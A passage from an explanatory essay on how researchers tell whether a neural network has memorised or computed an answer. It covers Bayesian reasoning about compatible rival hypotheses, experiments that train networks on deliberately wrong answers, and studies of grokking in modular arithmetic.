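However, picking a single winner hides the main problem, which is that the reasoner can miss one hypothesis when both are probably true. Schupbach and Glass therefore also counted how many of the hypotheses with a true probability above 0.5 the reasoner identified. The share was already below 75% when each hypothesis was still almost twice as probable if the other was false, and it fell to 35% as the competition weakened further. This second count seems more relevant for M and G, which do not compete directly, because we usually want to know whether a model can compute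 the answer, not just whether that is more probable than its having stored it.

### Ways to make rivals exclusive

Researchers can reword their hypotheses so that they do exclude each other. There are several ways to do this, each with a cost.

The simplest way to make two explanations exclude each other is to add "only". "The model has only stored the answer" and "the model can only compute it" cannot both be true. But "only" adds a claim that something is absent, which needs its own evidence. The identifier proves that the model has stored the answer, yet "stored only" reaches a probability of just 0.5, the same as "stored and can compute". Separating the two would require testing G itself, for example by changing the numbers in the question so that the stored answer is wrong. The new pair also leaves out two of the four combinations, "both" and "neither", so refuting one explanation does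 not establish the other.

A softer option is to reword each hypothesis with "mainly", since if an impact was the primary cause of the extinction, volcanism was not. Schupbach and Glass reject this rewording for two reasons. First, "The impact was the primary cause of the extinction" implies that the extinction happened, as does the volcanic version, so the extinction has a probability of 1 given either hypothesis. The scientists can then no longer judge how well an impact or an eruption would account for it, which was their aim. Second, the original hypotheses still compete, and replacing them with a different pair doesn't explain how.

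One explanation might attribute a network's correct answer mainly to memory, and another might attribute it mainly to computation. Both imply that the answer was correct, so its correctness cannot favour either. Other evidence, such as an intervention on the suspected lookup mechanism, can still favour one over the other.

Claiming that a model "mainly" uses one mechanism also requires a way to measure each mechanism's share, and there may not be a good one. Suppose a model has stored the answers to a set of questions and can also compute them, and its accuracy is 95%. Ablating either mechanism alone reduces accuracy to 90%, while ablating both reduces it to 25%. Judged by the separate ablations, each mechanism contributes 5 percentage points, which leaves most of the accuracy unexplained. We can't determine from these numbers which mechanism is the main one. This is called overdetermination,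 and researchers have also found it in real networks.

A safer method is to list every combination, as in the table, because the combinations exclude each other and one of them must be true. But the list grows quickly, from 4 combinations for two mechanisms to 1,024 for ten, and each combination needs a prior and a likelihood. Some combinations also need to be split further, since two mechanisms can work together in more than one way.

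Listing combinations raises another question, which is when to accept a longer explanation over a shorter one. "Stored and can compute" can never be more probable than "stored", because it says the same thing and more. Glass and Schupbach, in *Conjunctive Explanations*, argue that the longer explanation can still be better. They propose that adding H2 to H1 is worthwhile if

P(E|H1 and H2) / P(E|H1) > 1 / P(H2|H1 and E).

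The left side is the gain, the factor by which H2 makes the evidence more probable once we have H1. The right side is the penalty, which is high if H2 remains improbable even given H1 and the evidence. In our example, adding G to M multiplies the probability of a correct answer by only 0.95/0.925, or 1.03, while the penalty is 1/0.51, or 1.95, so adding G makes the explanation worse. If each mechanism alone gave a correct answer with probability 0.3, the gain would be 1.52 and the penalty 1.32, so the joint explanation would be better. This is a rule about which explanation is good, and a mechanism that isn't worth adding may still be true. In the first case, G still has a probability of 0.51 given M and the evidence.

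### Comparing at a more general level

Leah Henderson, in *On the mutual exclusivity of competing hypotheses* (2022), thinks that rewording is unnecessary because scientific rivals that look compatible are often exclusive already. She distinguishes general theories from the specific hypotheses that fill in their details. For example, "the planets go round the sun" is a general theory, and a specific hypothesis would add the number of planets and the size of each orbit. In her account, general theories compete with each other, as do specific hypotheses, and the competitors at each level are mutually exclusive.

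Curve-fitting shows the problem this is meant to solve. Suppose we want to know whether the relationship between two measured quantities is linear (LIN) or parabolic (PAR). PAR contains every curve of the form y = b0 + b1x + b2x², including the straight lines, where b2 = 0. If we identify each theory with its set of curves, LIN entails PAR and so can never be more probable than PAR, whatever the data. Yet scientists often prefer LIN when a line fits well.

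One response is to require b2 to be nonzero, which makes the two sets exclusive. The philosophers Elliott Sober and Malcolm Forster object that this "merely changes the subject", since scientists wanted to compare LIN with PAR, not with PAR minus its straight lines. Henderson instead denies that a general theory is the set of specific hypotheses it generates. LIN and PAR are then two separate theories, and we can give each its own prior. The likelihood of each theory is a weighted average of the likelihoods of the specific hypotheses it covers, as with "black" in the card example.

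A small example shows how the data can favour LIN. Suppose LIN has ten equally probable lines. PAR has a hundred equally probable curves, made up of the same ten lines and ninety proper parabolas. One of the lines gives the data a probability of 0.8, and every other curve gives them a probability of practically zero. The likelihood of LIN is 0.8/10 = 0.08 and that of PAR is 0.8/100 = 0.008. The data favour LIN by 10 to 1, although the line that fits belongs to both theories, because PAR also divides its probability among ninety parabolas that don't fit.

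We could treat networks similarly. One general theory might be that networks trained in a certain way have a single route to the answer, and another that they have two, either of which may be weak or inactive. Comparing these theories makes sense if we want to know what sort of mechanism a training method tends to produce, but it is less helpful for a particular network. If the second route is completely inactive, both theories allow for that network, and it is not clear what would make one of them true of it and the other false.

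In Glass and Schupbach's dinosaur example, we would use Henderson's approach to compare a causal diagram in which only the impact leads to extinction with one in which both the impact and volcanism do. They point out that even if we choose the second diagram, we still have to ask whether the two events together explain this extinction better than the impact alone. They compare this to medicine, where a diagram connecting colds, flu and malaria to their symptoms may be entirely right, but a doctor must still work out which of them a given patient has. They conclude that there is room for both approaches, Henderson's for choosing the diagram and theirs for using it. Many questions about networks are like the doctor's, since we can know that a model has two routes without knowing which one produced its answer to question 12.

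### The dispute in political science

Political scientists have argued about exclusivity in process tracing, which explains individual events, such as a war or a revolution, by looking for evidence of the steps that led to them. Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman developed a Bayesian version that uses mutually exclusive hypotheses.

Sherry Zaks (2017) objects in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)* that mutually exclusive explanations are "exceedingly rare" in social science. The paper classifies the ways rival hypotheses can be related and offers different guidance for each. Zaks reanalyses a well-known study of the Fashoda Crisis, an 1898 confrontation between Britain and France, and argues that the same evidence can lead to different and sometimes contradictory conclusions once researchers take these relationships into account. *Updating Bayesian(s)* (Zaks, 2020) goes further and argues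 that Bayesian process tracing, as it stood, introduced more bias than it removed. It gives the example of rebels, who may act out of greed, grievance or both.

Fairfield and Charman replied with Andrew Bennett in *Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield 2021). They accept that Bayes' rule also holds for hypotheses that can both be true, but they consider such hypotheses awkward and advise researchers to avoid them. M and G illustrate the difficulty. Adding the contributions of M (0.4625), G (0.4625) and neither (0.0625) to find the probability of a correct answer gives 0.9875 instead of 0.75, because models that do both are counted twice. Dividing G's contribution by this wrong total gives 0.47, so a correct answer would appear to make it *less* likely that the model can compute.

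They also argue that a claim like "greed matters" is too vague to test, because we cannot work out from it how probable any piece of evidence is. They want researchers to say how greed matters, and alongside what. Their exclusive hypotheses can share causes. For example, they write five hypotheses about mass protest against dictatorships, no two of which can be true together. The hypotheses draw on two possible causes, stolen elections and religious or nationalist leaders who are independent of the regime. In two of them, one cause is central. In the others, both causes are necessary, or the leaders are necessary and stolen elections help, or each cause contributes independently.

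Bennett and colleagues seem to be right about the mathematical part of the argument. Zaks had proposed that when two hypotheses work together, the probability that a clue is absent given both is the product of the probabilities that it is absent given each. Bennett and colleagues point out that this rule leads to a contradiction when one hypothesis is a special case of the other. Suppose a clue has probability 0.5 under "the network stores the answer" and also under "the network stores the answer in layer 5". The rule gives the clue a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 if both hypotheses are true. But both are true exactly when the layer 5 hypothesis is true, so the probability has to be 0.5.

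Zaks has a stronger case on the practical question. Researchers usually start with compatible hypotheses, and turning them into exclusive ones takes judgement. Bennett and colleagues recommend beginning with simple hypotheses, in which one cause is primary, and adding joint ones only if the evidence suggests that they would explain much more. This keeps the list short, but anyone who stops after the first round has left out "both", which in our example was the leading combination after a single correct answer. It is easy to include all four combinations from the beginning when a network has only two candidate mechanisms, but with ten, some version of the simple-first approach is probably unavoidable.

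### Conditions for exclusivity in networks

Two explanations of a network exclude each other if they cannot both be true. To find out what this requires, we look for ways that two different-sounding explanations could both be right, and add a condition to rule out each way. We use the digit adder for examples.

Two explanations can exclude each other only if they are about the same outputs on the same inputs. Suppose one researcher finds that the adder looks up the answer whenever one of the digits is 0, and another finds that it adds step by step when both digits are above 5. Both are right about the pairs they tested, even if their reports, "it uses a table" and "it computes the sum", seem to conflict. Claims about proportions can also be compatible, since the adder could store some of its answers and compute most of them.

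The two explanations must also be about the same network at the same stage of training. One researcher may find a lookup table in the adder after 1,000 training steps, and another may find an adding procedure after 50,000. The later finding does not show that the earlier one was wrong. A finding from a fresh copy trained from different random starting weights would not show this either, because the copy could have learned a different mechanism.

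Differences in the level of description are harder to notice. Suppose the adder multiplies each digit by ½, adds the results and doubles the total. One researcher says that it adds the digits, and another says that it takes their average and doubles it. Both are correct, but the second describes in more detail how this network adds. They would conflict only if the first researcher made a claim at the same level of detail, such as that no unit represents the average.

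Finally, each explanation must be a claim about the sole or main cause of the output. An adder might have two circuits that both feed the output layer. Given 3 + 4, one retrieves 7 from a table and the other computes it, and either would be enough. "A lookup circuit produces the answer" and "an adding circuit produces the answer" are then both true. Adding "and nothing else does" to each would make them exclusive, but both would then be false of this network. M and G in the worked example fail this condition too. They concern what the model has stored and what it can do, not which of these produced the answer on a particular occasion.

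If all four conditions hold, the explanations are rival accounts of the same computation. A network with given weights carries out one series of calculations on a given input, and each explanation is meant to describe the only or main procedure in that series. If the procedures differ at some step, at least one explanation must be false.

Two explanations exclude each other only if they differ at some step, and whether they differ can depend on the input. Suppose one researcher claims that the adder counts up from the larger digit, and another that it counts up from whichever digit comes first. On 3 + 4, the first procedure starts at 4 and takes three steps, while the second starts at 3 and takes four. On 4 + 3, both start at 4 and go through 5, 6 and 7. The explanations exclude each other for 3 + 4 but not for 4 + 3, so a researcher looking for the intermediate totals could decide between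 them only on pairs where the smaller digit comes first.

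## Wrong answers that a network can only have memorised

Researchers can tell much more easily whether a network memorised an answer or computed it when the two methods would give different outputs. They can arrange this by training the network on wrong answers. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, after replacing 2,000 of the answers (5%) with random wrong ones. For example, 3012 + 2473 might be given as 7143 instead of 5485. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the digit in the same place in the true sum, so correct addition could not produce even part of it.

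Their other task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The network saw separately that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen, and had to combine the two facts. With 20 invented people at each of three steps and 20 relations, there were 8,000 possible questions. The researchers trained a second transformer on 6,400 of them and gave 320 of these a randomly chosen person as the answer.

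By the end of training, both networks reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and also answered nearly all the held-back questions correctly. (For the sums, the researchers focused on the first digit of the answer.)

### Why a wrong answer is such strong evidence

The network cannot have worked out 7143 from the question. If it gives that answer, it must have stored something about this training example, unless it produced the number by chance or the experiment was flawed.

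The true sum carries a little information about the wrong answer, because none of their digits match. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) points out that when wrong labels always differ from the true ones, memorisation is not the only way to predict them. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) observed this effect in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. When they gave every training image of a handwritten digit a wrong label, accuracy on new images fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network had learned to avoid the correct digit.

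For the four-digit sums, avoiding the true answer helps very little. A network that computed the true first digit could rule out one of the eight possible first digits, but it would have to guess among the other seven. It would be right 14% of the time, far below 100%. For the whole answer, using the true sum this way reduces the possibilities from 8,000 to 5,103, which provides about 0.65 of the 13 bits needed.

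The wrong answers might also contain an accidental pattern, for instance because of a faulty random number generator. But a pattern that the network could learn from the questions would probably have made about 5% of its answers to the held-back sums wrong too, and it got nearly all of those right. Baygorrea and Gomes tested for such a pattern directly by drawing new wrong labels for images outside the training set. Their measure of memorisation rose on the training images and stayed near zero on the others.

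They also allowed for ordinary mistakes. A network that often confuses 4s with 9s will match the wrong label on some 4s that the researchers happened to relabel as 9s, without memorising anything. So they calculated a chance level from how often the network gives each wrong answer to images of that class in general.

The design goes back at least to *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), which showed that image networks could fit completely random labels perfectly, while their error on new images rose to 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Wrong labels are useful because a network could produce a correct label either by memorising it or by applying a general pattern. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) penalised memorisation while training an image network on data with 10% wrong labels.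 Accuracy on the mislabelled training images fell, while accuracy on the correctly labelled ones stayed high, which suggests that the network did not need to memorise most of the correctly labelled images.

The wrong sums come about as close to proving memorisation as an experiment can. But they show only that stored information contributed to the answer. The network may still have added the numbers while producing it.

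### Switching or overriding

Du and colleagues tracked the network's answers to the 2,000 corrupted questions during training. By step 4,000 it gave the *true* answer to almost all of them, although those answers never appeared in the training data. After step 5,000 the memorised answers began to replace them. The relational network went through the same two stages, though it never got all the true answers. (Other networks learn in a different order. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that networks fitted wrong labels slightly sooner than right ones when every training step used all the data, and Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, had language models memorise facts first and generalise from them later.)

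The network therefore had a working method for answering these questions before it memorised the wrong answers. Du and colleagues considered two hypotheses about what happened next. Under *switching*, the network learns a separate retrieval mechanism and skips addition entirely on corrupted questions. Under *overriding*, it always computes the sum and then replaces the result with the memorised answer. At most one of these can be true for a given question, and a network might instead do only part of the addition.

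The researchers predicted that under switching, the true answer would be undetectable in the network's internal activity on corrupted questions. They tested this on the sums with the logit lens, which reads an intermediate layer as if it were the last. At layer 2, the true first digit scored highest on about 50% of corrupted questions and the memorised digit on about 10%. At the final layer, layer 3 (counting from 0), the figures were about 0% and 100%. They found a similar sequence in a half-billion-parameter model that they trained from scratch on the same task.

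Always guessing the most common first digit would be right about 22% of the time, so 50% is well above chance. But a network could also score about 50% by adding the two leading digits and ignoring any carry. Du and colleagues give this shortcut as a reason for not relying on a trained probe here, since a probe could learn it. The logit lens is not trained, so it cannot learn the shortcut, but the network could have. The result therefore shows that the network had done at least part of the addition by layer 2, but not necessarily all of it.

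On the relational task, a linear probe trained at layer 5 recovered the true answer for just over 30% of corrupted questions, compared with 5% for guessing among 20 people. The test set had only 64 questions (a fifth of 320), but about 20 correct answers is still far more than the 3 expected by chance.

### Would switching leave no trace?

Du and colleagues conclude that these results strongly support overriding. The probes alone do not justify this conclusion, because the prediction holds only for an early switch. A transformer runs every layer on every input, and it has to combine digits from both numbers to recognise a corrupted question, by which time the addition may be well under way. A network could also run addition and retrieval side by side and select one result in the last layer. The true sum would then be visible at layer 2 even though retrieval did not use it.

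Suppose that a trace of the true answer has probability 0.95 under overriding, 0.95 under a late switch and 0.02 under an early switch. The trace favours overriding over an early switch by almost 50 to 1, but does not favour it over a late switch. If "switching" covers both kinds and they are equally probable, the trace favours overriding over switching by only about 2 to 1.

A network can retain computations that it does not use. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained image networks on partly shuffled labels, mostly until the networks fitted nearly all of the labels. The networks then did poorly on new images, but a simple probe on a hidden layer, built from the same corrupted data, usually did better than the network, in one case by 189%. Their follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during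 Memorization* (2026), found that this hidden ability largely peaked early in training and then declined much less than the network's own accuracy. In many cases, editing the last layer's weights was enough to make the network use it.

The follow-up also reports that its probes beat chance even on untrained networks, which is a reason to be cautious about probes. This is less of a worry for the relational task, because an untrained network has no information about who Adam's mentor is.

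Liu and Lu found something similar in networks that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap round as on a clock face. When 80% of the training labels were wrong, the networks answered new sums poorly. When the researchers kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, accuracy on new sums became nearly perfect. The frequencies they removed still reproduced most of the wrong labels. The rule and the memorised answers were in the same neurons, but in different components of their weights.

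### How one network can do both

The rules-and-facts model of Farné and colleagues shows mathematically how this is possible. Each input is a list of d random numbers. Most labels follow a rule, the sign of a weighted sum of those numbers, and the others are +1 or −1 at random. A linear classifier also takes the sign of a weighted sum. If its weights match the rule exactly, it gets only half of the random labels right, and changing the weights to fit those labels makes it worse at the rule.

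A kernel method, which Farné and colleagues use as a model of a very wide network, has more freedom. It compares a new input x with every training input x_i and computes

f(x) = Σ w_i K(x, x_i),

where the w_i are learned weights and K measures similarity. A simple choice is K = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ². Here ρ is 1 when the two inputs are identical and close to 0 when they are different random inputs. With d = 10,000, for example, ρ is typically about 0.01 for different inputs, so ρ² is about 0.0001.

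The ρ² term is therefore negligible unless the input is one of the training inputs, so the method can use this term to store a correction for one training input with little effect on others. The ρ term is also small for each pair of different inputs, but thousands of these contributions add up in the direction of the rule.

Suppose the rule gives −1 for a training input whose random label is +1. The ρ term might contribute −0.6 and the ρ² term +1.6, for an output of +1. The method has computed the rule's answer, but the larger ρ² term overrides it. A probe could find that answer, but the memorised label does not depend on it. Deleting the −0.6 would change the output to +1.6, which still has the memorised sign.

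Farné and colleagues also calculate the ratio μ₁/μ⋆ that best balances the two terms for a squared-error loss. At this ratio, the method recalls every random label and still applies the rule as accurately as any kernel method of this type can. The ratio is about 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random and about 0.44 when half are, so the storage term needs more weight when more labels are random.

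They tested whether ordinary networks can achieve something similar, with telling cats from dogs as the rule and random labels for 1,228 pictures of cars as the answers to memorise. They trained a four-layer network, then refitted only its output layer. The version that best classified new cats and dogs still got every car label right. But cars do not look like cats or dogs, so the rule and the stored answer never conflict over the same picture, unlike in the corrupted sums.

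### What the interventions add

Researchers have to interfere with the computation to find out whether memorisation *uses* the computed answer. Du and colleagues first extracted two circuits for each task, one for answering new questions and one for giving memorised wrong answers. The circuits overlapped substantially, and the one for new questions was often contained in the other.

This overlap is weaker evidence for overriding than it may seem, because two independent mechanisms would also overlap if they received the question through the same attention heads. For the sums, the memorisation circuit included a very large share of the network's connections, so almost any other circuit would have overlapped with it.

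A better test was to remove information about the intermediate person from the network's activations in the relational task. To answer a new question about the crush of Adam's mentor, the network has to identify the mentor as Drew. It can recall a memorised wrong answer without identifying Drew, because "Adam", "mentor" and "crush" already identify the question. The researchers trained a probe to identify the intermediate person, deleted the activation directions the probe used, and repeated this until a new probe's accuracy was below 10%. They then put the altered activations back into the network.

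When they did this, the probability of the memorised answer fell substantially, especially at layer 2, but it fell less than the probability of the correct answer to new questions. This supports overriding more than a late switch. It also counts against the kind of independent outvoting in the kernel example, where deleting the rule's contribution does not change the memorised label.

The main weakness is that the deletion may have removed more than information about Drew. "Adam" and "mentor" together determine the intermediate person, so the deleted directions may also have carried information about those two words, and any retrieval mechanism would need that information. The researchers compared the effect with that of deleting a random direction or the average direction for intermediate people. But a probe for 20 people can use up to 20 directions in each round, so deleting as many random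 directions as the probe used would have been a fairer control.

For the sums, they used the network as it was at step 1,000, when it still gave the true answers to corrupted questions. They copied the activations of its units outside the attention heads into the finished network, one layer at a time. In the higher layers, this sharply reduced the memorised answers but had little effect on new sums.

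One unit in the network normally responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The true sum of 3536 and 4028 is 7564, which falls in the second range, but the training data gave 6108. After the network had memorised this wrong answer, the unit's activation on the question dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, while its general pattern of responses changed little. The network seems to have stored the wrong answer partly as an exception in units that it also uses to add, which is hard to reconcile with a wholly separate retrieval mechanism.

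### A look-up table or storage spread over many parts

Du and colleagues also asked how the network stores memorised answers. Under the *look-up* hypothesis, the network uses particular words and intermediate results as a key, and retrieval fails if the key does not match a stored entry. Under the *distributed* hypothesis, many parts of the question each provide some evidence for the memorised answer, so the network can often still produce it after losing one part. Disabling an important attention head should therefore damage memorised answers badly under the look-up hypothesis and less severely under the distributed one.

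The researchers disabled heads by forcing each position to attend only to itself. In the relational task, four heads mattered most, and they disabled two of these together because both read the same word. Each time, performance on new questions fell sharply, while recall of memorised answers fell much less. For the sums, disabling the heads that read the two leading digits badly damaged addition and did less damage to recall of memorised answers. Disabling the heads that read the second digits reduced recall by about the same amount but hardly affected addition.

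This is good evidence against a table that requires an exact match, but not against one that accepts the closest match. If we hide the leading digit of both numbers, the remaining six digits would still distinguish more than 99% of the 2,000 corrupted questions from every other corrupted question, so a closest-match table would also degrade gently. Such a table may be one way to implement distributed storage, in which case the two hypotheses are not really rivals.

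The evidence from larger language models is mixed. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) added noise to several models and found that their attention heads recovered less well on memorised text than on other text. It takes this as a sign that memorisation relies on specific components, but the noise could equally have disrupted storage spread across the whole model.

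Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for circuits behind word-for-word recall in GPT-Neo-125M, a small language model. They collected 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model could continue exactly for 50 tokens (words or parts of words). A circuit with 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, was enough to control whether recall began, and one with 14 connections was enough to control whether it continued. Corrupting the starting circuit also disrupted recall already in progress, reducing the model's accuracy on the next memorised token from 97% to 12%. The circuits for continuing recall did not work well for starting it.

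Lasy and colleagues suggest that a compact trigger might retrieve information stored throughout the model, so both hypotheses could be right about different parts of the process. However, their circuits are fragile. They worked when the researchers replaced activations with those from carefully matched texts, but generally not with zeros or averages.

Exact recall is also weaker evidence of memorisation than a wrong sum. Some of the Wikipedia passages are formulaic, such as a short biography followed by "Category:1907 births". A model that had learned Wikipedia's conventions could predict much of such a passage without storing the page.

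### Memorisation without wrong answers

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) avoids this problem by using an artificial language whose predictability can be calculated exactly. The language has 60 words in six categories of ten. Each sentence contains one word from each of the categories A, B, C, D and E, in that order, and a word from category U at the beginning or end. This allows 2,000,000 sentences. The training set contained half of the 100,000 possible ABCDE combinations, and so half of the sentences.

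A model that has learned nothing needs 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits to encode a sentence. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly, but not which sentences were in the training set, needs log₂ 2,000,000 = 20.93 bits, which is 14.51 bits fewer. If a model saves more than 14.51 bits on sentences from its training set, it must have stored information about that set.

Strictly, this is true only on average. A model could happen to save more than 14.51 bits on each of certain sentences, but it would have to make others less probable. If the sentences it made more probable had nothing to do with the training set, a large random sample of sentences would not beat the baseline by more than a small sampling error.

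Memorising the training set perfectly would also save only one more bit per sentence. A model that did this, and gave every other sentence a probability of zero, would still need log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.93 bits per sentence.

The researchers trained transformers of three sizes. Early in training, performance on familiar and unseen sentences improved together towards the baseline in all three. The smallest model stayed close to the baseline. The largest eventually did better than the baseline on familiar sentences and became much worse on unseen ones, and the middle one did the same to a lesser degree. By the end, the largest model gave nearly every familiar sentence they sampled a higher probability than nearly every unseen one. The researchers found the same pattern in three repetitions with different data and starting weights.

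This design needs no false data, so it can detect memorisation of correct examples. But it does not show which sentences the model memorised, whereas 7143 is evidence about one specific question. It also requires researchers to know the grammar completely, and nobody can calculate the corresponding baseline for English.

The two studies seem to conflict on whether memorisation harms generalisation. Wang and colleagues found that it did in their larger models, while the networks in Du and colleagues' study memorised and generalised almost perfectly. The difference comes partly from the tasks. The probabilities of all sentences must add up to 1, so a model that already knows the grammar can make familiar sentences more probable only by making unseen ones less probable. A network that memorises 3012 + 2473 = 7143 doesn't have to make the right answers to other sums less probable, because each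 sum has its own set of possible answers.

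## A network that memorises first and generalises later

Du and colleagues' network learned to add first and memorised the wrong sums later. When every training answer is correct, some networks do the reverse. They quickly fit the training examples, do badly on unseen examples for a long time, and then become accurate on those too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this in *Grokking* and gave it that name. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) write in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that one of the researchers discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before a holiday.

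Power and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in the gaps in tables of operations, such as division modulo 97. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. Trained on half of the table, the network got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It barely improved on the other half until step 100,000, and took nearly a million steps to get it right.

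### Adding on a clock

Modular addition works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Many grokking studies use a modulus of 113 instead, so 55 + 71 gives 13, because 126 − 113 = 13.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It fitted the training pairs early, but became accurate on the others only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. The researchers then worked out from the weights and activations how the trained network adds.

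It treats numbers as angles. On the 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine. At frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network combines two numbers using the angle-addition formulas:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

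For each possible answer c, it then computes

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

This equals 1 if c is the right answer and is lower for every other c.

A single frequency does not separate the answers well. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five "key frequencies": 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is too high by 8 scores about 1.4.

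We can write any table of output scores as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and remove a frequency by setting its waves to zero. Loss measures a network's error, and is close to zero when the network gives the right answer with near certainty. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the key frequencies, the loss rose significantly. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network uses these frequencies to add, although researchers have since disputed which trigonometric procedure such networks follow.

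### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues used the key frequencies to define two measures that they could apply to earlier stages of training.

*Restricted loss* is the loss when only a constant and the terms cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the five key frequencies are kept. These terms depend only on the sum of a and b, so they are the same for 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 and cannot contain an answer stored for one particular pair.

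*Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when only the five key frequencies are removed. Nanda and colleagues expected memorised answers to be spread over all the frequencies, so that removing five would hardly affect them.

They found three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
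| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The trigonometric circuit formed well before the network became accurate on unseen pairs. This is possible because the stored answers can outweigh it. Suppose the stored part of the network adds 5 points to one answer and the trigonometric part adds 3. On a training pair, both add their points to the right answer, which gets 8. On an unseen pair, the stored part may add its 5 points to a wrong answer, which then beats the right answer's 3. If the stored part later adds only 3 points and the trigonometric part adds 5, the right answer to the training pair still gets 8, but the network now gets the unseen pair right too.

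### What each observation supports

The network's correct answers on the training pairs don't favour either explanation. Its near-perfect accuracy on almost 9,000 unseen pairs refutes the explanation that it only memorises, unless its table of memorised answers generalises in some simple way. A table that ignored the order within each pair would get only about 30% of the unseen pairs right, because the rest don't have their reverse in the training set.

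Such tables occur in practice. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network to add numbers on a 23-hour clock, using 75% of the possible pairs. For each pair, the network first added its representations of the two numbers, so it always gave 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 the same answer. After memorising the training pairs, it correctly answered unseen pairs whose reverse was in the training set and failed on the others. About 72% of the unseen pairs had their reverse in the training set, so a score of 72% on unseen pairs would not have been evidence that it had learned to add.

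High accuracy on unseen pairs does not show that the stored answers have gone, since a network can have both. If the stored answers still determined the outputs, the network would fit the training pairs without its key frequencies, but excluded loss shows that it became steadily worse at this during circuit formation. In the finished network, Nanda and colleagues also removed the ten directions in the activations that carry the sines and cosines of the key frequencies. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from assigning equal probability to each of the 113 answers.

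These results concern only the outputs. The network may still contain information about the training pairs that it no longer uses, just as Ketha and Ramaswamy found hidden abilities in image networks. Applying the measures to early training is also a problem because, as Barez and colleagues note, researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and apply them retroactively. If the network had briefly developed a partial rule at some other frequency, excluded loss would have counted it as memorisation.

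Whether the network memorises or computes therefore depends on the stage of training. At epoch 1,000 it relied on stored answers, at epoch 5,000 it was shifting from memorising to computing, and by epoch 20,000 it computed the sums.

The network may later lose its ability to compute the sums. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that test accuracy can drop substantially if training continues far beyond grokking, and calls this "anti-grokking". Weight decay, which penalises large weights, made the drop smaller in one of the paper's two networks.

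### Circuit efficiency

The stored answers already fit the training data, so it is not obvious why training should replace them. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the replacement to weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Training therefore favours circuits that produce high scores from small weights. They call such circuits efficient. If the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but takes longer to learn, the network will memorise first and generalise later.

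A simulation tested this reasoning using two fixed tables of answers, one representing each circuit. Grokking occurred when the generalising table was more efficient and slower to learn than the memorising table. When the generalising table was less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both were equally fast to learn, generalisation was not delayed.

Whether memorising or the rule is more efficient should depend on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit needs larger weights to store more examples, whereas a rule covers new examples without larger weights. Suppose the rule incurs a penalty of 100 and memorising incurs 0.1 per example. The rule then has the lower penalty only above 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size.

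To check this, they trained networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared them with networks whose outputs came almost entirely from the trigonometric circuit. As predicted, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores as the dataset grew, and the others did not.

They also predicted that grokking could go into reverse. They trained a network on all the pairs until it was perfectly accurate, then continued training it on a small subset. Below the critical size, memorising is more efficient, so the network should lose its ability to answer the other pairs. Accuracy on those pairs did fall sharply to near zero once the subset was small enough, and they named this "ungrokking". As they had also predicted, the size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay, because a stronger penalty does not change which circuit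 is more efficient.

This reversal is better evidence than grokking itself. Every account of grokking was designed to explain a late rise in test accuracy, so that rise does little to favour one over another. If the rival explanation is only that the rule takes a long time to find, it gives no reason to expect the network to lose the rule, because the network already answers every example in the subset correctly. If the reversal had not happened, that would have counted heavily against Varma and colleagues' account.

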